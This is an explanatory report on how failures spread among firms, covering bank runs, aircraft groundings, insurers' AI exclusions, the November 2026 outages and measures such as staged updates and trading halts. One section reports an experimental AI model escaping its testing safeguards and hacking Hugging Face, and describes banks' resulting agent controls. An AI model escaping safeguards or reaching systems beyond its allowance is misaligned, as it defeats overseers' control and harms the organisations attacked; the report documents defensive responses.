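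Signature Bank in New York lost a fifth of its deposits that Friday, and regulators closed it on Sunday. About 90 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, and it was known for serving cryptocurrency firms, as was Silvergate, which had announced its closure the same day SVB disclosed its bond losses. First Republic in San Francisco lost about $100 billion of deposits that quarter and failed on 1 May. Two-thirds of its deposits had been uninsured, and its many low-interest mortgages had lost value, like SVB's bonds.

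Customers were thus responding to real similarities, but a bank that shared them would not necessarily have failed without a run. Jiang and other economists estimated soon afterwards that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, relative to their size, but that only about 1 per cent relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Most banks with similar losses survived because their customers had less reason to leave. Shares in Western Alliance, another bank popular with technology companies, fell by almost half on the Monday, but it lost only about a tenth of its deposits that quarter and stayed in business.

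Other banks gained deposits after the failures, including about $50 billion at JPMorgan Chase, by the bank's own estimate. As in Lang and Stulz's study, the failures hurt the competitors that most resembled the failed firms and helped those that customers considered safer.

The US government treated the panic as one that needed broad help. On Sunday 12 March it guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, and the Federal Reserve offered every bank loans against its bonds at full face value, even though their market price had fallen. A sound bank could then repay customers who withdrew their deposits without selling bonds at a loss.

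AI had no known part in any of this, but depositors could react just as quickly to a faulty lending model, and with less information. Banks publish figures for their bonds and uninsured deposits, so a careful customer could have worked out which banks resembled SVB. But banks rarely disclose which models approve their loans. The Federal Reserve also could not lend safely against loans that might turn out to be bad.

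### Two aircraft and two kinds of halt

Regulators can stop firms that have had no failure of their own. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both times, an automated system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

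China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and Europe did so a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March 2019, when satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. The groundings took 387 aircraft at 59 airlines out of service. Fifty-seven of those airlines had not had a crash, but all their aircraft had the same flight-control software, MCAS. Southwest, the largest operator, estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income by $828 million that year. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how strongly it could act.

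The regulators drew the right conclusion, and acting on it earlier would have saved lives. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. It allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on the software, relying on pilots to follow a procedure for shutting off the automatic movement. The Ethiopian crew tried that procedure but could not regain control.

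The recall of the Airbus A320 family in November 2025 involved far more aircraft and ended far sooner. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 pitched down suddenly on a flight from Cancún to Newark, and at least 15 people went to hospital after it landed. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November, it told airlines that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320s in service, needed a change. European regulators ordered airlines to make the change before the affected aircraft carried passengers again.

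Most aircraft needed only the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours to install. Some older ones needed new computers. Airlines cancelled flights over a busy weekend, and Avianca, with more than 70 per cent of its fleet affected, temporarily stopped selling tickets. By Monday fewer than 100 aircraft still needed fixing. AI was not involved here either, but an earlier version of a model could be just as useful to a bank if the supplier had kept it and the bank could still run it.

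Both halts were justified because they removed the risk of another crash while passengers could still fly on other aircraft, with some inconvenience. The MAX made up less than 2 per cent of the world's airliners in 2019. Grounding 6,000 A320s for twenty months would have removed about a fifth of the world's fleet, and some travellers would have driven instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

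Deciding whether to turn off a faulty model is harder for a bank, because the activity the model protects continues without it. Suppose a fraud-screening model prevents $5 million of fraud a day at each bank that rents it, but a fault lets through another $2 million. If a regulator ordered every bank to switch it off while payments continued, each would lose $7 million a day instead of $2 million. It would be better to keep the model and have staff check the kind of payment it gets wrong. The case for switching off a faulty lending model is stronger, because banks can delay new loans for a few days at modest cost, whereas bad loans may stay on their books for years.

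If a faulty lending model would cost a bank $2 million a day and pausing it would cost $500,000 a day, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the bank has the fault is above 25 per cent. But a pause costs more when every bank pauses at once, because applicants can't apply elsewhere. If three of bank A's ten rivals rent the faulty model, a regulator that could quickly identify them could stop those three instead of all ten.

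### Insurers and the fear of ten thousand claims

Liability insurance pays when a customer or another outsider successfully sues a business. It lets a firm survive larger losses, but only if the insurer can pay. In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used an AI agent, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

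Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million AI claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance in a given year that it fails everywhere. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in 100, which could ruin it. A premium that covers the average cost is adequate in the first case, but in the second the insurer also needs billions in reserve.

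Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability policies, another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to products and completed work. The definition, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", so courts might have to decide whether a credit score counts as a response.

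In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a broader exclusion that probably matters more to banks and insurers. A faulty lending model or a chatbot's bad financial advice usually costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property. Businesses normally insure against claims for such losses through policies for professional errors and for lawsuits against directors. Berkley wrote its "absolute" exclusion for those policies, and it applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

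Nobody yet knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, has seen more insurers ask state regulators to approve their use of Verisk's wording and expects rapid adoption. But McMullin thinks some insurers will hold back for fear of losing customers, or will charge more to cover AI. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, also expects the wording to spread widely because insurers rely heavily on ISO's forms. That reliance could lead insurers to withdraw cover at about the same time, even if each decides separately.

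A firm that has never had an AI incident could then lose its cover for AI claims at its next annual renewal. If its policy for professional errors had covered up to $20 million, it would now have to pay a $20 million claim over its AI from its own capital. It could set more money aside, buy special AI insurance or stop using AI for some tasks. A large bank could bear the extra risk, but a small broker might lose clients whose contracts require it to be insured.

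Insurers acted much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they gave airlines seven days' notice that they would sharply reduce cover for harm to people on the ground from war or terrorism. Even airlines that had not been attacked needed this cover to keep flying, because aircraft owners and some governments required it. Governments promised to fill the gap, and the aircraft stayed in service. AI exclusions are less disruptive, since they usually take effect at renewal and leave a firm's other activities insured.

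Insurers also have reasons to exclude AI. An insurer bankrupted by 10,000 AI claims could no longer pay for fires and accidents, which would harm customers who never used AI. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, argued that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. Verisk benefits when insurers use its forms, but his argument is reasonable. Exclusions protect insurers from a shared loss by leaving that loss with the firms that use AI, which may be less able to absorb it.

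### Banks that restricted their own agents

Firms can also react to another firm's failure by changing their own systems. In 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped its testing safeguards and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Several American banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in the AI agents they had built for themselves, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026).

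These banks are limiting how long agents can work and which systems they can reach. They are keeping passwords and records away from the agents, separating test systems from live ones, and preparing to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Separating test systems might also have prevented Knight Capital's smaller loss in 2011, which came from test data.

Banks had already begun blocking outside AI agents. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted agents were reaching customers' accounts and that banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were rushing to contain the danger. A bank can restrict its own agents without taking anything from its customers, but blocking outside agents may also stop ones that customers chose and find useful.

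Like SVB's customers, the banks inferred that a failure elsewhere might reveal a weakness in something they relied on. But a depositor who withdraws money weakens the bank and gives other depositors more reason to withdraw theirs. A bank that restricts its own agent doesn't make other banks less safe, so the restriction does little harm even if the suspicion proves wrong or every bank does the same.

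It is not known how much protection the new controls provide. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not say which banks had made which changes, and nobody has published a test of the results. One source also said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest AI models. If a newer model is better at catching fraud, a bank that delays adopting it will keep losing money the model could have saved.

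## The outages of November 2026 and the question of a common cause

Between 12 and 16 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, the US air traffic control network, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had serious technical failures. Around the same time, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, lost an internal communications system. The timing led people to suspect a single cause. Several bankers, politicians and security specialists thought AI had contributed indirectly, by finding so many software flaws that firms were installing fixes faster than they could test them.

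| Outage | Date and length | Scale | Stated cause | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November, almost 24 hours | Customers in 74 countries | Hidden defect in a July software fix | Common cause of harm to customers in many sectors |
| US air traffic network | 13 November, over four hours | 12,462 flights cancelled that day | Faulty installation of a router (preliminary) | Sector-wide |
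| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Delayed payments | Software bug | Mostly firm-specific, with some transmission through payments |
| United Airlines | 16 November, about an hour and a half | Some departures delayed | Not disclosed | Firm-specific |
| NSA | Week of 16 November | One internal system | Botched security fix, according to a senator's office | None known outside the agency |

### Microsoft's email service

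Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a set of gateway servers. In July Microsoft installed a defective fix on them. Under heavy load, tasks inside Windows blocked one another until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

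The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together exposed it. Planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. When one server froze, its traffic moved to others with the same defect, which increased their load. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding within two hours. If the remaining fifth had carried all the traffic, each server would have had five times its usual share.

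Within Microsoft, the outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Every server had the same defect, and each one that failed made the next more likely to fail. Spare servers couldn't help because they ran the same code. Engineers couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old, so they had to write a new update. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) dates the disruption from 16.20 UTC on Thursday to 16.10 UTC on Friday.

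Microsoft's outage was a common cause of its customers' problems, since none of them passed the fault to another. But it harmed far more firms than it stopped from operating, because banks can usually process payments and airlines can usually fly without email.

### The air traffic network

At about 3.30 p.m. in New York on Friday 13 November, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights across the United States. The FAA halted departures nationwide until 8.15 p.m. It was the second nationwide halt since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The first was in January 2023, when a system that sends notices to pilots failed.

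The trouble came from about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the FAA traced the attempts to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network recovered once L3Harris, the contractor that maintains it, blocked both sites. The attempts also disrupted controllers' backup lines.

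This was the only one of the five outages that stopped a whole sector. The FAA and its contractor are outside the airline business, so their failure was a common cause, and even airlines whose own systems worked perfectly could not take off. Airlines had nothing to switch to, because the country has only one air traffic control network. The halt also covered the areas of the five centres that had not reported trouble, just as regulators grounded the 737 MAX even at airlines that had not had an accident.

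Published counts of the disruption differ. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines, but cautioned that it could not attribute all of them to the halt. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, put the figure at nearly 20,000. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) counted more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. The higher figures probably include the weekend, when airlines were still repositioning aircraft and crews.

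Early reports said only that a router had malfunctioned. By early December the FAA and L3Harris had both placed the fault in the same equipment but gave different accounts of what was wrong with it. L3Harris had been replacing old copper wires with fibre-optic lines, and at El Dorado it installed a device made by Juniper, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), to connect the new line to older parts of the network. On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that the change to fibre had made the problem worse. The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the preliminary cause was a "bad installation". ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford said the router could not configure itself because the main fibre line was faulty.

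HPE says its device worked exactly as the installer had configured it. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reported that L3Harris had asked the maker of the new routers to change their software. But HPE says it does not make the router that needs the change, according to *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026). If HPE is right, the change is for the other type of router in the mismatch.

Each of these explanations suits the company that gave it. L3Harris pointed to the equipment, Bedford to the installation and HPE to the installer. The US Transportation Department also has an interest, because after the outage it nearly doubled its request for money to modernise air traffic control, to $50 billion. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person as saying that the inquiry had not reached a final conclusion by 1 December.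 On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that the department needed to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

Technicians had installed the same devices elsewhere in the network at least 68 times without trouble, according to Funk. That record does not rule out a sizeable risk. If one installation in 23 caused a flood, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of completing 68 in a row without one. The earlier successes are also weak evidence about an unusual site, such as one with a faulty fibre line. Microsoft's July fix similarly ran worldwide for months before conditions arose that exposed its defect.

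### JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines

On Monday 16 November, Chase said that a software bug affecting its internal hardware systems was delaying transactions. Thousands of customers also reported trouble with other large banks and with Zelle, a service that sends money between bank accounts. A Chase spokesman said that other banks' transactions slowed only if Chase was a party to them (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*). Zelle's operator said its network was fully working.

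Suppose a Bank of America customer sends $50 through Zelle to a friend who banks with Chase, and a fault at Chase delays the payment. The customer sees only that the money hasn't arrived, and may well blame Bank of America, whose app is open, or Zelle, whose name is on the screen. If a bank sends 600,000 payments a day and one in six goes to a Chase customer, a fault at Chase could delay 100,000 of them even though the sending bank's systems are working. Complaint counts therefore reflect which companies customers blame, and can make one bank's failure look like the failure of several.

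Those delays meet the test for transmission from Chase to other banks, because the payments would have arrived on time if Chase's systems had been working properly. The harm seems to have been small. Chase expected to fix the problem by the end of the day, whereas in the Federal Reserve simulations of a large bank's outage, the bank could send no payments all day.

But delayed payments don't explain why some customers had difficulty opening their accounts at other banks, which should not depend on Chase. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo as having had outages that week too. If they did, Chase's explanation covers only part of what happened, and the banks could have had separate faults with a similar origin.

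United's outage on the same day is easier to classify. The airline told customers that a broad technical problem was affecting its systems, and later said it had fixed the fault behind some delayed departures. According to EconoTimes' *United Resolves Outage Delaying Departures as U.S. Carriers Rebuild Schedules* (2026), the problem did not affect aircraft already in the air or United Express, the regional flights sold under United's name. United did not say which system was at fault. Airlines were still rebuilding their schedules after Friday's halt, and the extra work might have strained United's software, as late cancellations strained Southwest's crew program in 2022. That would link two of the outages, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

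### More flaws and more fixes

Language models can now search large amounts of software for security flaws. Microsoft's monthly release in July 2026 fixed 575 flaws, a number that Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* attributes to an "AI deluge". In November Microsoft fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025, according to the security company Qualys, cited in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed (Forlini, citing CNBC).

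More fixes can cause more outages even if each one is as safe as before. Suppose one fix in 10,000 causes a serious outage at the bank that installs it. A bank that installs 60 fixes a month has a 0.6 per cent chance of such an outage that month. With 1,200 fixes, the chance is about 11 per cent. Ten such banks would go from about one outage every 17 months between them to more than one a month. If staff also have less time for testing and the risk of each fix doubles, each bank's chance rises to about 21 per cent. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and a bank doesn't use every product that Microsoft fixes, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

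Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency fixes now go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing. These fixes often change parts of the system that everything else depends on. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff sometimes lack the time to test updates fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit a flaw once it is known. He considers this a necessary phase that should ease as firms repair the underlying problems, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs.

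Most known flaws never lead to an attack, as far as anyone can tell. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. If a firm knew which flaws attackers would exploit, it could install those fixes first and test the rest properly. But it has to decide before the attacks happen, and some attacks go undetected.

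The claim that rushed fixes caused particular outages rests mainly on statements by people with access to the institutions involved. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched fixes were linked to the NSA's outage and to "banking outages". Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, said on 24 November that security fixes made in real time in response to AI were causing recent banking glitches.

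These statements deserve some weight because Moynihan can find out what went wrong at Bank of America and Warner's committee oversees the NSA. But Warner's spokesperson did not identify the fixes or the bank systems that failed. Executives may also prefer an explanation in which their staff were hurrying to protect customers. Nikesh Arora, who blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, runs Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Arora and the other outside specialists may be right about the general danger without knowing what happened at Chase.

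Even if rushed fixes did cause the bank outages, the outages would not necessarily be AI-driven incidents. An AI model that correctly finds a flaw has worked as intended, and the harm begins when people install a bad fix. It would be different if a model had recommended the faulty fix. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, warned Forlini that the AI may not predict what else a fix will break, and that the person approving it sees only the AI's recommendation. Nobody has shown that an AI model recommended a faulty fix in November.

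### One attack, one component or one pressure

People who said the outages had a common cause could have meant that one attacker caused them, that the same faulty component failed in several places, or that one pressure made many firms more likely to fail. Each of these claims has to be checked against different evidence.

A single attack would probably have left traces of the same intruder or the same malicious code in more than one of the failed systems. Microsoft, the FAA and United each said they had no indication that an attack had caused their outage, and Chase ruled one out. Microsoft also said it had no sign that AI agents were responsible. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related.

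Investigators can miss an attack in the first few days, so the early denials were only moderately strong evidence against one. Later findings strengthened the case against an attack considerably. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect it had introduced in July, and the FAA and L3Harris traced theirs to a construction project. Neither explanation requires an attacker. There is much less public evidence about United and the NSA.

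A single faulty component could have caused all the outages only if every failed system contained it, as was the case with CrowdStrike's software in 2024. Microsoft's defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from the standard version of Windows, so it could not have frozen computers at Chase or the FAA. The loss of email did not set off the air traffic failure either. The main disruption at Microsoft ended at 11.10 a.m. in New York on Friday, more than four hours before the radar signals became unreliable, and the air traffic fault lay in the connection between old and new parts of the FAA's own network. Chase and United alone could still have shared a faulty component, since neither has published a full explanation, but there is no evidence that they did.

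The third possibility, a pressure on many firms, is compatible with Clayton's statement. Two banks could each install a bad fix for a different flaw on the same weekend. Investigators would find no attacker, shared component or link between the outages, but the same surge in newly found flaws would have made both more likely. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that week that companies' efforts to install fixes were at times causing short-term disruption, which was consistent with the administration's position that the outages were not coordinated.

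This is a weaker common cause than a power cut or a faulty update, because it raises the chance of failure at each firm but doesn't determine when any of them fails. It may still bring failures closer together in time. Microsoft normally publishes its monthly fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, which was 10 November. A bank that installed them over the following weekend would have had its first busy day with them on Monday 16 November, when Chase's payments slowed. The timing suggests a possible link, but Mondays are also busy for banks that have changed nothing.

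### Which outages rushed fixes could explain

They do not explain the air traffic failure, which had by far the most visible effect on any one sector. L3Harris was replacing copper wires under a programme that was already more than 70 per cent complete. A technician installed new equipment at El Dorado, and no official account mentions an urgent security fix.

Microsoft's outage fits only partly, if at all. The change in July was a software fix, and testing did miss its defect. But Microsoft had tested it under load and run it for months, and neither Office Watch nor Constantin describes it as a security fix. An Associated Press report on 16 November said the problem had arisen during an upgrade, which suggested a change made that same day, but later findings place the faulty change in July. Microsoft's preliminary report blamed an unrelated problem for the loss of nearly 14 per cent of the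 servers' capacity, whereas its final report refers to planned maintenance.

Chase attributed its outage to a software bug, which neither supports the theory nor rules it out, because rushed fixes and other changes can both introduce bugs. The statements by Warner's office and Moynihan make rushed fixes a plausible cause of at least some of the banking trouble. The only public explanation of the NSA's outage comes from people reporting what the agency told Congress, and it points to a botched fix. United's outage isn't evidence either way until the airline identifies what failed.

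The theory therefore has reasonable support for the banks and the NSA, little for Microsoft and none for air traffic control. The firms' records of changes to their systems would test it much better. An investigator could check whether each failed system had received an urgent fix in the preceding days, and whether removing the fix restored service. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, sent them questions after the outages, according to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters. The office could collect these records from all the banks, including those that installed the same fixes without trouble.

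### How often outages cluster by chance

Four dated outages in five days may seem too many for coincidence, but this depends on how many outages of similar prominence happen in a normal year. Suppose they occur independently at an average of m a week. The chance of four or more in a given week is then:

p = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

The chance that at least one of a year's 52 weeks has four or more is 1 − (1 − p)^52.

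| Prominent outages per year | Average per week (m) | Chance of four or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 26 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 52 | 1 | 1.9% | 63% |

A cluster like November's would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a year with only 12 such outages, but more likely than not in a year with one a week. The table divides the year into fixed weeks, whereas the November outages ran from a Thursday to a Monday. Counting any seven-day period makes the yearly chance of a cluster much higher, at about 2 per cent with 12 outages a year, 25 per cent with 26 and 90 per cent with 52.

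Which row applies is uncertain. Nationwide ground stops are very rare, but disruptions at Microsoft are more common. The University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026) records another that ended on 24 July, after Microsoft reversed a network change. The count of 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025 is about 65 a week, though most would never reach the national news. Journalists' choices also affect how many are reported. An airline fault lasting an hour and a half might have received little attention in an ordinary week, but it was treated as part of a pattern because it came three days after a national ground stop.

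By the same calculation, if a shared pressure to rush fixes doubled the number of prominent outages from 26 to 52 a year, the chance of at least one seven-day period with four or more would rise from about 25 to 90 per cent, even though every outage was still independent of the others. A cluster is therefore some evidence that outages have become more frequent, but it doesn't show why. That evidence is weaker without the air traffic failure, which rushed fixes did not cause, because at 26 outages a year there is about an 80 per cent chance of at least one seven-day period with three or more.

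## Measures that keep failures apart and what they cost

A measure that stops one kind of spread may do nothing about another. A bank with a second AI supplier can keep working when the first goes offline, but the two suppliers' models may approve the same bad loans.

| Measure | What it can limit | What it does little about | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Outages and withdrawn products | Mistakes that different models share | Spare capacity that must be tested and paid for |
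| Varied selling rules | Fire sales | Outages | Some clients' protection starts later |
| Staged updates | Faults that show quickly | Faults that take weeks to show | Slower security fixes |
| Order limits and trading halts | Runaway orders and sudden price falls | Bad loans and unpaid debts | Blocked trades, and selling that moves elsewhere |
| Manual fallback | Outages | Wrong answers that nobody has noticed | Trained staff who are seldom needed |
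| Capital and cash | Unpaid debts and runs | Services that have stopped | Dearer or scarcer loans |
| Supervision of suppliers | Faults at shared suppliers | Similar reactions by separate firms | Compliance work and a false sense of safety |

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

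Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their errors had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some inputs involved awkward geometry that several students had mishandled, sometimes in different ways.

Using several programs still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a typical program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. A majority vote among three would have removed about 95 per cent of failures. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million. Advocates of the method objected that professional teams following stricter procedures would have made fewer errors in common.

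A bank that runs three fraud models and follows the majority should likewise expect an improvement, but it can't calculate the size of that improvement by multiplying the three error rates together. Language models may gain less from voting than the students' programs did, since their developers train them on much of the same text and their measured errors are often strongly correlated. When the models disagree, the bank can send the payment to staff, but it gets no warning in the dangerous cases, when all three agree on a wrong answer.

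### A simulated market of AI wealth advisers

Varying the AI models may matter less than varying the rules for acting on their advice. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI advisers that choose and trade investments for clients. The market has 20 large American shares, with returns drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022, and in the main version the advisers manage 5 per cent of it. Each adviser uses one of five model providers to assess the shares, and the largest provider serves about 80 per cent of clients.

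A separate automatic check runs every day. Half the advisers reduce their clients' holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve a client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15 per cent from its peak.

Kohli isolated the part of each price movement that the advisers caused and measured the fall that was exceeded in only 1 per cent of five-day periods. This fall was 1.41 per cent when advisers managed 5 per cent of the market and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. A different set of runs with the main settings gave 1.95 per cent, so these figures are rough. Comparisons between measures are more reliable because Kohli tested each measure on the same simulated prices and clients.

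| Measure | Change in the extreme fall | Effect on clients, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| More personal advice | +6% | +0.41 |
| Large random changes to each adviser's opinions | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36% | +0.54 |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% | −0.02 |
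| Cap on the advisers' combined trading | −35% | 0.00 |
| Five-day trading, different rules and the cap together | −63% | +0.36 |

The effect on clients combines returns, risk and trading costs. The combined measures benefited clients, but this benefit disappeared in some other versions of the model, so Kohli concludes only that the measures did clients no measurable harm. The cap took effect when the advisers' combined trading passed 20 per cent of normal daily volume, and then limited that trading to 10 per cent. When used alone, the cap operated on 15 per cent of days, but when combined with the other two measures it operated on fewer than 1 per cent, because they had already reduced the rush to sell.

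The best measure depends on why the advisers sell. When they all reacted to volatility, giving clients different rules reduced the extreme fall by 65 per cent, while slower trading reduced it by 19 per cent. When they all reacted to losses, slower trading reduced the extreme fall by 34 per cent, and different rules had no clear effect.

More providers made no difference because the models' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the automatic checks took money out of the market. Diversity did help when a single provider spread false information. An error at a provider with 80 per cent of clients lowered prices by 1.05 per cent, while an error at one of ten equal providers lowered them by 0.19 per cent. When the same false news reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 per cent in both cases.

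Kohli also proposes a fragility index that a regulator could calculate without knowing which models the advisers use:

Fragility = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here Y measures how strongly trading moves prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is how much the advisers' combined net trading varies from day to day, as a share of normal volume. The feedback, κ, is the further fall that advisers cause by reacting to a fall. If a 1 per cent fall makes them sell enough to lower prices by another 0.2 per cent, κ is 0.2, and the total fall is 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 per cent.

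Kohli tested the index in 240 simulated markets with different settings, using the first half of each to forecast extreme falls in the second. In markets held back for the test, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation, compared with 23 per cent for the advisers' share of the market and none for the concentration of model providers. Leaving out the feedback made no difference to the forecast. To use the index, a regulator would need the total of all the advisers' trades, which platforms could add up in encrypted form without revealing any client's trades.

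In a replay of the 2020 crash, advisers with 10 per cent of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. The combined measures reduced that effect to about 2.5 points. In a replay of 2008, the advisers made the fall slightly shallower because they had sold early and begun buying again by the low point.

These results depend heavily on how the simulated advisers behave, and they follow fixed rules with no language model. A real model might advise millions of clients to sell all their stocks, and then the number of providers would matter much more. Other investors appear only in the formula for prices, so nobody buys when prices are low or sells ahead of the advisers. Kohli also tested the index only on markets from the same simulator. The ranking of measures is plausible and agrees with the earlier example of funds with different selling thresholds, but the percentages aren't forecasts.

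### Updates, limits and halts

Staged updates, which go to a few customers first, would have limited the CrowdStrike crash, but they are slow to reveal that an AI model has become slightly worse. Suppose the first customers screen 10,000 payments a day, and a faulty update raises missed frauds from 10 a day to 15. Chance alone moves the daily count by about three, so the supplier needs about four days of payments to be confident that something is wrong. It also has to wait for victims to report the frauds, which could take weeks.

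A slower release also leaves known security flaws open for longer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published four months before the November outages, warned that firms would have to install fixes faster and more often in any case, and that this would cause more errors and disruption. A bank can install fixes quickly with less risk of disruption by testing them automatically and keeping the previous version ready to restore, as airlines did with the A320.

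Limits on automated orders work faster, and they stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022, but they sometimes block large orders that clients want. They also apply to one firm at a time, so ten firms that may each sell $50 million can still sell $500 million together. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once. This stops a faulty program, but if many firms did it while prices were falling, their buy orders would disappear too.

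In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall halts it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent fall triggered a halt on four days in March 2020. Halts give buyers time to find money and firms time to check their systems, but they can't ensure that anyone will want to buy when trading resumes.

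Investors who fear a halt may also hurry to sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, but setting the limits so close together gave investors a reason to sell quickly.

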